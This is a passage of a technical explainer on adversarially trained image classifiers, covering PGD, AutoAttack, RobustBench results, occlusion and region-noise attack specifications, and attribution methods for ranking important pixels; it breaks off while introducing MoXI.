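# Occlusion and noise attacks on the important features of adversarially trained image classifiers

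## Adversarial training and how it is tested

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "lorry". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. A training procedure uses labelled examples to set the network's adjustable numbers, called weights. Someone who knows the weights can usually switch the label by changing the picture too faintly for a person to notice. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, trains the network on pictures that an attack has already altered to fool it, so that it learns to label them correctly.

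### Pixels, scores and margins

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. Each colour pixel contributes three, for red, green and blue, each between 0 (none of that colour) and 1 (as much as the screen can show). Most of the research uses two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and networks commonly take its photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write small changes as fractions of 255.

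The network computes one score per class from this list, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. If a picture of a cat gets 12 for cat, 9 for dog and 4 for lorry, the label is "cat" and the margin, the gap between the top two scores, is 3. An attacker needs to close that gap and push another class ahead. Networks also convert scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which here gives cat about 95%. These probabilities can badly mislead an attacker, for reasons explained below, even though they look more informative than the margin.

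### Three ways to measure a change

Suppose a grey image has three pixels with values (0.50, 0.20, 0.90). Changing every pixel slightly could give (0.52, 0.18, 0.91), while painting the last pixel mid-grey gives (0.50, 0.20, 0.50). The first alteration changes more pixels, but the second changes one pixel by a larger amount, so which is bigger depends on the measure.

| Measure | What it computes | Faint nudge | One grey pixel |
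|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | the largest change to any one value | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| l2 | the square root of the summed squared changes | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| l0 | how many values changed at all | 3 | 1 |

(Strictly speaking l0 is not a norm, but everyone files it with the others.)

Most work on adversarial training uses l-infinity, with a limit, epsilon, of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The nudge is within the limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), and would be even if the attacker nudged every pixel of a million-pixel image. The grey pixel is over the limit because its change is nearly thirteen times as large as epsilon. The permitted images form a small box around the original, and an attacker may pick any image in the box.

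### Training as a min-max problem

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to make the average loss small, where the loss L measures how wrong the network is on an image x with correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is near zero when the network is confidently right and grows without limit as that probability falls. Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first:

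$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

For each training image, the inner part searches for the perturbation δ within epsilon that raises the loss the most. The outer part changes the weights so that the loss is low in this worst case.

The formula is attractive because it comes with a guarantee. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no permitted perturbation fools the network on that image, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, because the loss has many separate peaks within the box. Mądry and colleagues argued from experiments that this matters less than one might fear. For individual test images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), they started the search from 100,000 random points in the box. The peaks they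 found were far apart but had very similar heights, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find significantly higher peaks, but acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out an isolated higher one.

The guarantee also covers only perturbations in the permitted set, which the designer chooses. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) set the perturbation to zero on pixels that a person or another network had marked as important, hoping to keep useful but fragile detail available for learning. An earlier method, which they compare with theirs, does nearly the reverse and reduces the perturbation allowed on unimportant pixels. Both methods count as adversarial training, but they train networks on quite different perturbations.

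### Projected gradient descent

The inner search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, performs gradient ascent on the loss.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point in the box around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Its sign shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step, α, in the harmful direction.
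4. Project the result back into the permitted set: pull any value that has strayed more than epsilon from the original back to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 back into that range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Redgrave and Czajka use typical settings for CIFAR-10, with ten rounds, a step of 2/255 and an epsilon of 8/255. A pixel that starts at its original value and is always pushed in the same direction reaches the limit after four rounds and stays there. The other six rounds let pixels change direction as neighbouring pixels change. A much older attack, the fast gradient sign method, amounts to a single round with a step of epsilon.

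Training then computes the loss on the altered images, with their original labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The attack runs again on the next batch of images, using the updated weights. Each PGD round needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a training step with ten rounds takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. On ImageNet, people use fewer rounds to save computation. The four main robust classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained against only three rounds at 4/255.

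Because step 3 uses the sign of the gradient, every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full step, however little it matters to the decision. The l-infinity limit allows this because it does not restrict how many pixels change. The training perturbations are therefore faint and spread over the whole picture.

### AutoAttack

PGD is used to test networks as well as to train them, and for some years most papers tested their defences with it. But a weak attack makes a network look robust even if it isn't. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many inflated results to two faults in PGD, its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss.

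Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 reproduces the fault in the loss. The scores for the cat picture become 1200, 900 and 400. The network makes the same decisions as before, so it is no more robust. But the probability of "cat" now rounds to 1 on a computer and the others round to 0, so the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero and PGD has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient vanished for nearly every pixel value. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD effective again.

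To fix the loss, they attack the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat this ratio is 3/8, and multiplying the scores by 100 gives 300/800, which is the same number. To set the step size, they wrote Auto-PGD, which starts with a large step of twice epsilon and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent moves raised the loss, or the best result has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.

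AutoAttack combines these with two existing attacks and has no settings for the user to tune:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 rounds.
- Auto-PGD on the rescaled margin, aimed at nine rival classes in turn, for 100 rounds each.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, again with nine targets.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and works only by querying the network, up to 5,000 times per image. It can catch networks whose gradients are useless.

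Each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. Croce and Hein tried the combination on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence, not a definitive one. It has become the standard, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (June 2026) still described it as "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark".

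### RobustBench and its scores

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to published models under fixed budgets. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in the paper *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy as the fraction of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. No one can compute that number for a realistic network, so the leaderboard reports the fraction still classified correctly after the attacks tried. This fraction is an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a better attack can lower but not raise.

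A small demonstration on the project's package page shows the bound tightening for a single adversarially trained network, tested on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network's accuracy is 58% against plain PGD and 54% against the first Auto-PGD. The Auto-PGD version with the rescaled margin then fools the network on one more image, which lowers its accuracy to 52%.

RobustBench keeps the bound reasonably tight by excluding models that have zero gradients, contain random components or run an optimisation while classifying, since these features tend to hinder attacks without making the network more robust. It also issues a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2% beyond the gradient-based attacks, which suggests that something is wrong with the gradients. One model's robust accuracy fell from a published 52.4% to 18.5% under AutoAttack, and then to 7.4% when the maintainers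 ran Square Attack with 30 restarts.

The table below lists the leading entries for l-infinity perturbations on the package page, with an ordinarily trained network for comparison. The last column, computed from the other two, is the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that were misclassified after the attacks.

| Test | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
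|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L trained with the MIMIR method | 78.62% | 59.68% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% | 100% |

The gain is real and large. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10 in 2017, against weaker attacks than these. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, though the table partly obscures this because the robust Swin-L is a much stronger design than the ordinary ResNet-50 beneath it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design, and found that the robust ones lost on average 7.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

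Some sources name a different leader. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added an operation that suppresses small variations inside the network to top models from the leaderboard, and reported 75.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet under AutoAttack. Bunzel, who ranks by AutoAttack alone, puts these models first. RobustBench lists them at 73.10% and 58.92%, below the models that they modify. These lower figures are the ones to use, because RobustBench counts the best known estimate for each model, whether from AutoAttack or from an attack tailored to the defence. Another attack probably broke images that AutoAttack had missed.

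The records are also rather old. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. As of August 2025, the code had last changed in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Newer methods that are not on the leaderboard may well do better.

A score of 73.71% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images means that for 7,371 of them, no attack tried so far has found a label-changing perturbation within 8/255. Such perturbations may still exist, and the score does not measure robustness to perturbations outside that limit. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes "necessary but not sufficient", and they list sparse perturbations and adversarial patches among the tests they might add later.

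For image changes outside the box, an ordinary network can be more accurate than adversarially trained ones. The package page includes a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog, where the ordinary network classifies 74.4% correctly and three adversarially trained ones classify 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which, according to the same page, does help on average across the full set of common corruptions that includes fog. Robustness may or may not, therefore, carry over to a new kind of change.

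Fog and PGD perturbations both affect the whole image. A sticker over a road sign, a hand in front of a face or a burst of noise on one part of a sensor changes only a few pixels, but by far more than epsilon, and the classifier's decision may depend on those pixels. It is therefore unclear whether high robust accuracy carries over to images whose most informative part is hidden or noisy.

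## Specifying the corruption and comparing it with the training budget

Before testing whether robust accuracy carries over, a tester has to state exactly which changes the attacker may make. Hiding the most informative part of a cat photograph could mean putting a grey square over the face, blacking out scattered pixels or pasting on an optimised pattern. A classifier may withstand one of these and fail on another. A complete specification includes a mask, a limit on its area and a rule for what replaces the masked pixels.

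### Mask, area and content

A mask, m, is a grid of zeros and ones with the image's height H and width W. It has a 1 at every pixel that the attacker may change, and all three colour values of a pixel share its entry. The area limit caps the fraction of ones:

$$\frac{\|m\|_0}{HW} \le \rho_{\max}$$

The fraction's numerator is the number of non-zero entries. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) uses this fraction for an attack that draws thin, scratch-like rectangles over a nominal 1% or 2% of an ImageNet photograph (roughly 500 or 1,000 pixels).

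Masks of equal area can differ in effectiveness. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, at a nominal 2% coverage and with 10,000 queries, the scratches changed the label of 98.4% of images, a set of irregular pieces 96.4%, and a single patch 93.6%. The three attacks also search in different ways, so shape may not explain the whole difference. The 2% is nominal because the scratch attack stops adding rectangles when the average coverage over a batch of images reaches the limit, so a single image can exceed it. Enforcing the limit on every image is safer for comparing classifiers.

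Occlusion replaces whatever lies under the mask:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot c$$

The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so the image keeps its old values where m is 0 and takes the new content c where m is 1. In uniform occlusion, c is a single colour across the whole mask. In free-content occlusion, the attacker picks each masked value separately:

$$c_i = k \;\text{ for every } i \;\;\text{(uniform)}, \qquad c_i \in [0,1] \;\text{ for each } i \;\;\text{(free content)}$$

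The names vary between papers. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, call the second kind "non-uniform". Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, call it "multiform" and define each occluded pixel as its old value plus a change of at most ε. If ε is 1, this is free-content occlusion. If ε is 8/255, it is only a norm-bounded perturbation inside a rectangle, so a reader has to check ε before comparing results. Guo and colleagues also allow occlusions at non-integer pixel positions, where m is fractional for the partly covered pixels at the edge.

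Region noise adds to the old content instead of replacing it:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(x + m\odot n), \qquad n_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Each n is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1, so about half of all draws leave a pure white pixel unchanged. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) used this formula in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, with outlines that people drew around objects as masks. They tested seven noise levels, from 30/255 to 210/255, with ten draws per image at each level, and swapped m for 1 − m to put noise on the background. A given σ makes a larger total change on a larger region, so they repeated the test with noise scaled by its l2 norm.

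### How much the attacker may search

The same formulas can describe attacks of different severity. In the mildest, a rule sets the mask in advance, such as by greying out the 25 pixels that score highest on an attribution map, which estimates each pixel's influence on the output. A stronger attack keeps the grey fill but searches for the mask that does the most harm. The strongest searches for both the mask and the pixel values inside it.

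Guo and colleagues define a network as robust to an occlusion of a given size only if its label stays the same wherever the occlusion is placed in the image. They proved that checking this property is NP-complete. A 5 by 5 square has 784 whole-pixel positions on a CIFAR-10 image, so trying them all in one colour takes little compute. An exhaustive search takes much more compute if the images are larger or the occlusion's pixel values can vary.

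A 100 by 50 rectangle has 21,875 possible positions in a 224 by 224 image, and running PGD at every one would be very slow. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) therefore splits the strongest attack into two steps. The attack first slides a grey rectangle over the image and keeps the position with the highest loss. It then runs PGD on the pixel values inside the rectangle, allowing changes of up to half the full range. A faster version tries only the 30 positions where the gradient is largest. The best position for a grey rectangle may not be the best for an optimised pattern.

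Accuracy should fall as the attacker gains freedom. Let A(x) be the set of altered images that a specification permits for x. The classifier is robust on x only if it labels every member of A(x) correctly. If a second specification permits all of these images and some others, the true robust accuracy cannot be higher, because the added images can only add failures. It is strictly lower if, for at least one x, the classifier labels every image in the smaller set correctly but mislabels one of the added images.

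This argument requires the larger set to contain the smaller one. The search must include the rule's mask, allow the same fill, and keep the same area limit. A rule that picks the 25 highest-scoring pixels usually produces a scattered mask, which a search over 5 by 5 squares never tries. The search may then leave accuracy higher than the rule does, even though it was supposed to be the stronger attack.

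Even when the sets are properly nested, measured accuracy can be higher on a larger set than on a smaller one, because it is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. For example, PGD might start from random content and end with something less harmful than plain grey. A tester can prevent this by starting each attack from the result of the weaker one and, as in AutoAttack, counting an image as a failure once any attack succeeds.

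A better search can also lower accuracy without any change to the permitted set. In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) gave several attacks the same total budget (an average change of 4/255 per value) and the same caps on individual pixels, mostly near 12/255. Their new attack added a reward for using the budget on pixels where the gradient was above average. Ordinary attacks put about 11% of their total change into the most important tenth of the pixels, while the new one put 19% to 30% there. Its success rate against ten adversarially robust models was 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points higher than that of the best matched attack. One of the ten was the WideResNet-94-16 at the top of the CIFAR-10 table above. A tester should therefore check that a new attack isn't simply a better optimiser before attributing a drop in accuracy to a change in the specification.

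### Sizes on a CIFAR-10 image

After specifying the corruption, a tester can compare its size with the training budget, here the usual 8/255. A 5 by 5 square covers 75 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, or 2.4%.

| Change | l-infinity | l2 | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| every value moved by 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 × √3072 ≈ 1.74 | 96 |
| 5 by 5 square, every value moved by 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 × √75 ≈ 3.46 | 30 |
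| noise of σ = 0.25 on the same square | about 0.65 | 0.25 × √75 ≈ 2.17 | about 15 |

(The noise figures are typical values before clipping and differ from draw to draw.)

The square's largest pixel change is about 13 times epsilon, but its l2 norm is only twice that of the largest permitted perturbation, and the sum of its changes is less than a third of that perturbation's. The square would fit within Shirian and Vadaei's total budget, which is 48 for an image of this size, but it would exceed their limits on single pixels.

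Neither set of changes contains the other. Adding 0.02 to every value is within epsilon, but no 25-pixel mask allows it. Painting the square grey is an ordinary occlusion, but it changes some values by far more than epsilon. The sets share only changes that are within epsilon and confined to a permitted mask. Perfect robustness to one set therefore does not imply robustness to the other.

Raising epsilon until the box contains the square is impractical. Every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so at an epsilon of 0.5 the attacker could turn every image into the same grey rectangle, and no classifier could then tell the classes apart. Training can fail at a much smaller epsilon. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training on face images made no progress at 16/255.

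### A classifier with a hundred features

The damage depends on which features the corruption changes as well as on its size, because a classifier weighs some features more heavily than others. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of a hundred features by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". Ten features have a weight of 1, and the other ninety have a weight of 0.1. For one image, the total is 2, so the margin is also 2.

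The worst perturbation at an epsilon of 0.03 lowers every feature by 0.03. It shifts the total by

$$0.03 \times (10 \times 1 + 90 \times 0.1) = 0.57$$

which leaves 1.43, and the label stands. Epsilon would have to exceed 2/19, or about 0.105, before any perturbation could flip it. By the usual test the classifier is perfectly robust on this image.

Suppose that each of the ten main features is 0.5 above the fill colour. Occluding all ten lowers the total by 10 × 0.5 = 5, from 2 to −3, and the predicted class changes from cat to dog. Covering any five of them would be enough. Using only minor features that are also 0.5 above the fill, the attacker would have to cover 41. An attacker who can choose the content freely can shift the total further. If the main features are at 0.8 and the fill is at 0.3, setting all ten to 0 lowers the total by 8, compared with 5 for the fill colour.

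Noise is much less efficient because its parts partly cancel. Independent noise of standard deviation 0.25 on the ten main features shifts the total by a random amount with standard deviation 0.25 × √10 ≈ 0.79. To flip the label it has to lower the total by 2, or about 2.5 standard deviations, which happens in about 0.6% of draws. But if the attacker may take 100 draws and keep the worst, the chance of at least one flip is

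$$1-(1-0.0057)^{100} \approx 0.44$$

The same noise on the same image gives a failure rate of 0.6% if the tester reports the average draw, or 44% if the tester reports the worst of 100. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) uses a criterion between these two, under which an image is robust if its failure rate does not exceed a stated tolerance. This image would count as robust at a tolerance of 1% but not at 0.1%. Any result for region noise therefore needs to be reported with its number of draws and its counting rule.

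### Random noise and worst-case noise

The gap between a random change and a designed one has a fairly complete theory, at least for classifiers whose decision boundary (the surface where the label changes) is nearly flat. For a linear classifier with weights w, the smallest l2 change that flips the label is the margin divided by the l2 size of w. Here that is 2/3.30 ≈ 0.61. If the attacker must stay inside a mask S, only the weights inside it, w_S, count:

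$$\text{distance within } S = \frac{\text{margin}}{\|w_S\|_2}$$

This is a special case of a formula in the appendix to *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016). They mainly study "semi-random" noise, in which the attacker finds the worst change along m randomly chosen directions out of d. They proved that for a linear classifier the required change is about √(d/m) times the unrestricted minimum. When m = 1, the noise is purely random and the factor is √d, or about 55 on CIFAR-10. When m is 1% of d, the factor is 10.

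| Where the attacker may work | Smallest flipping l2 change | Relative to no restriction |
|---|---|---|
| all 100 features | 0.61 | 1 |
| the ten main features | 0.63 | 1.04 |
| ten random directions | about 1.9 | about 3.2 |
| ten minor features | 6.32 | 10.4 |

Masking the main features requires almost no change to the image. The last row requires a change of 2 in every feature, which is more than a pixel's range, so no real image could satisfy it. Random directions fall between the two and provide a useful baseline, which is √(3072/75) ≈ 6.4 for a 5 by 5 square. If a much smaller multiple flips the label, the square must hold more than its proportional share of the classifier's sensitivity.

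Fawzi and colleagues extended the law to slightly curved boundaries and checked it on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The measured changes averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction, even when the attacker was limited to 1% of the directions. However, none of the four networks was adversarially trained.

Noise has a matching formula. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, worked it out for bell-curve noise with any pattern of strengths and correlations, which includes noise that is zero outside a mask. With independent noise on m features, the total size needed is the unrestricted minimum times

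$$\sqrt{m}\,\frac{\|w\|_2}{\|w_S\|_2}$$

up to a constant that depends on how often the noise has to succeed. For the toy classifier the factor is 10 when the noise covers everything, 3.3 on the ten main features and 33 on ten minor ones. Concentrating noise on the features that matter therefore cuts the required total to a third.

The relation also works backwards, from noise failures to designed ones. If noise of standard deviation σ flips a linear classifier's label with probability μ, the nearest error lies at a distance of

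$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example at CIFAR-10 size. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical l2 size of 5.54, and if it causes 1% errors, there is an error only 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer. On a 5 by 5 square the gap is much narrower. If noise of 0.25 causes 1% errors there, it has a typical size of 2.17 and a designed pattern needs 0.58, roughly a quarter as much. Random noise is a less feeble attack in a small mask than over a whole image.

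Real networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that most test images fell close to the line that the formula predicts. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model deviated most, with its nearest errors further away than its error rate under noise would predict. An adversarially trained MNIST model did not fit the pattern at all, since it had become more robust to small perturbations but not to noise. It would therefore be unwise to infer one kind of robustness from the other in adversarially trained classifiers.

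For a boundary of any shape, if noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This distance is measured from the noisy image, not the clean one, so an attacker who starts with an ordinary noisy image needs only a small further change.

Survival under noise is much weaker evidence than failure. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, considered an image at distance ε from a flat boundary and random changes drawn from a ball of radius δ in n dimensions. They proved that the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

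$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

When δ is ten times ε, the bound is about 34% for the 75 values of a small square. For 3,072 values it is about one in ten million, so a tester could draw many noise samples without seeing any effect.

Their experiments show a weaker form of the same contrast. They trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and a gradient attack could fool the typical network on 90% of test images. For each vulnerable image they drew 2,000 random changes up to five times as large as the successful attack, and at least one draw changed the label for only 2.6% of these images. At ten times the size, the figure was 41%. That is far above the bound for a flat boundary, probably because the attack followed a single gradient direction and often overestimated the distance to the nearest error. Curved boundaries could also raise the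 figure. For a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, noise at ten times the size changed the label for only 2.5% of the vulnerable images.

The bound fixes the total size of the noise. Region noise usually has a fixed standard deviation per value instead, so its total size grows with the square root of the number of values in the mask. Sutton and colleagues warn of the same complication for changes with a fixed l-infinity size. With a flat boundary, the chance that one draw of region noise flips the label is

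$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\text{margin}}{\sigma\,\|w_S\|_2}\right)$$

and the number of pixels does not appear in it at all. Everything depends on the margin, the noise level and the weights inside the mask. Spreading the noise of the toy example from the ten main features to all hundred raises the failure rate only from 0.57% to 0.77%, because the other ninety weights add so little. For a linear classifier, anyone can read those weights off a list. A deep network has no such list for its pixels, so the tester has to estimate which ones matter.

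## Finding the features a model relies on

An attribution map estimates how much each pixel in a single image influences the classifier's output. Sorting the pixels by these estimates gives an order in which to cover them or add noise to them. The common methods differ in how they define influence and in how many times they run the network.

### Rankings from gradients

The cheapest method treats the network as if it were linear near the image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient of the class score S with respect to every pixel value. These gradients are the weights of the linear function that best fits the network around that image, so a tester can read them like a linear classifier's weights. The map keeps the largest of each pixel's three colour values:

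$$M_{ij} = \max_{k}\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ijk}}\right|$$

This takes one forward and one backward pass, the same work as one round of PGD.

The gradient describes only tiny changes, however, and covering a pixel is usually a large one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, yet setting x to 0 would wipe out the whole output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image x′, often plain black, to the real one:

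$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the average gradient is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the full change in output. For any network, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Approximating the integral requires computing the gradient 20 to 300 times.

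A pixel that already has the baseline's colour gets a score of zero, however much the network depends on it. With a black baseline, a black cat's fur scores zero, even though covering it with a grey square might well change the predicted label. A tester who plans to cover pixels in grey should therefore use a grey baseline.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, ranks regions instead of pixels. A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of small grids, called feature maps, that record where various patterns occur. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map A^k in the last convolutional layer (Z is the number of cells), uses the averages as weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

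$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

For the VGG network, this produces a 14 by 14 grid in which each cell corresponds to a 16 by 16 pixel block of a 224 by 224 photograph. Computing the grid takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

### Rankings from covered images

The other two methods need no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered one part of the image at a time and looked at how the classifier's output changed. In the notation used for occlusion, each mask position m gets the score

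$$D(m) = S(x) - S\big((1-m)\odot x + m\odot c\big)$$

Mapping the important features by sliding an occluding square across the image takes one forward pass per position, or 784 for a 5 by 5 square on a CIFAR-10 image. Selvaraju and colleagues show one example, using a photograph of a cat and a dog, where Grad-CAM produces a very similar map with a tiny fraction of the computation.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the n pixels or patches of the image, and f(S) is the network's output when only the set S is visible. The value of feature i is its average contribution over all sets of other features that could already be present:

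$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

*Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) takes the log-odds of the correct class, log(P/(1 − P)), as the output. The log-odds are close to the margin when one rival class scores well above the other rivals. For the cat picture with scores of 12, 9 and 4, the log-odds are 2.99 and the margin is 3.

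| Method | What it measures | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| input gradient | effect of a tiny change to each pixel | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| integrated gradients | gradient averaged from baseline to image | 20 to 300 gradient calls |
| Grad-CAM | weighted activity in the last convolutional layer | 1 forward and a partial backward pass |
| sliding-window occlusion | drop in score at each position | 1 forward pass per position |
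| Shapley values, exact | average contribution over all sets | 2^196, or about 10^59, forward passes for 196 patches |
| Shapley values, sampled | the same, over random orderings | about 196 forward passes per ordering |

For the linear classifier with a hundred features, integrated gradients, single-feature occlusion and Shapley values agree if they all use the fill colour c as their baseline. Each gives feature i a score of w_i(x_i − c_i), which is 0.5 for each of the ten main features and 0.05 for a minor feature that is also 0.5 above the fill. The input gradient gives only the weight, which is 1 for a main feature and 0.1 for a minor one. A main feature that already has the fill colour therefore scores 0 with the first three methods but 1 with the gradient. Covering that feature has no effect, but adding noise to it is as harmful as adding noise to any other main feature. So for this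 classifier, the gradient ranks the features correctly for region noise, and the other three methods rank them correctly for occlusion.

### Deletion curves are occlusion attacks

To check a ranking, researchers remove features one step at a time, most important first, and plot the model's accuracy or confidence after each step. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) credits Petsiuk and colleagues with popularising these deletion curves, along with insertion curves, which start from an empty image and add features back. In an early version of the test, Samek and colleagues randomly varied the intensities of the top k pixels and measured the drop in score (*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, 2015).

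An occlusion attack guided by an attribution map follows the same steps. It ranks the features, covers the top k and runs the classifier. If A(k) is the share of images, out of those classified correctly at first, that are still classified correctly with k features covered, the attack success rate is 1 − A(k). An attacker who is allowed to stop early can do slightly better, because a label sometimes flips after eight patches and flips back after twelve. Samek's version is also an attack, but it replaces regions with noise.

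A researcher studying explanations holds the model fixed and treats a steep deletion curve as a sign of a good feature ranking, while a robustness tester treats it as a sign of a fragile model. A flat curve is ambiguous for both, because the model may be robust or the ranking may have missed the features that matter. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to mathematical axioms because they could find no empirical test that distinguished between faults in the model, faults in the attribution method and artefacts of deleting pixels. Those artefacts need separate checks. Results also depend on the size of the pieces removed, on what replaces them, and on whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the true one, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* points out.

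### Two features when either is enough

Suppose a network recognises a cat by its ears, and one visible ear is enough. Its output is min(1, x₁ + x₂), where each x is 1 if that ear is visible and 0 if it is covered. Covering either ear alone leaves the output at 1, while covering both lowers it to 0. Single-feature occlusion therefore gives both ears a score of zero. The input gradient does too, because the output is flat around the point where both ears are visible.

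Integrated gradients and Shapley values do better, giving each ear 0.5, but these scores still don't show that the output falls only when both ears are covered. Suppose a third feature, the tail, adds 0.6 to the output, and the label is "cat" as long as the output is above 0.8. The Shapley values are then 0.6 for the tail and 0.5 for each ear. An attacker who can cover two features and picks the highest-scoring ones covers the tail and one ear, which lowers the output from 1.6 to 1.0 and leaves the label unchanged. Covering both ears would have lowered the output to 0.6 and changed the label.

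### MoXI

Sumiyasu and colleagues designed MoXI (short for Model eXplanation by Interactions) to take such overlaps into account. An interaction is the joint effect of two features minus their separate effects:

$$I(a,b) = f(\{a,b\}) - f(\{a\}) - f(\{b\}) + f(\varnothing)$$

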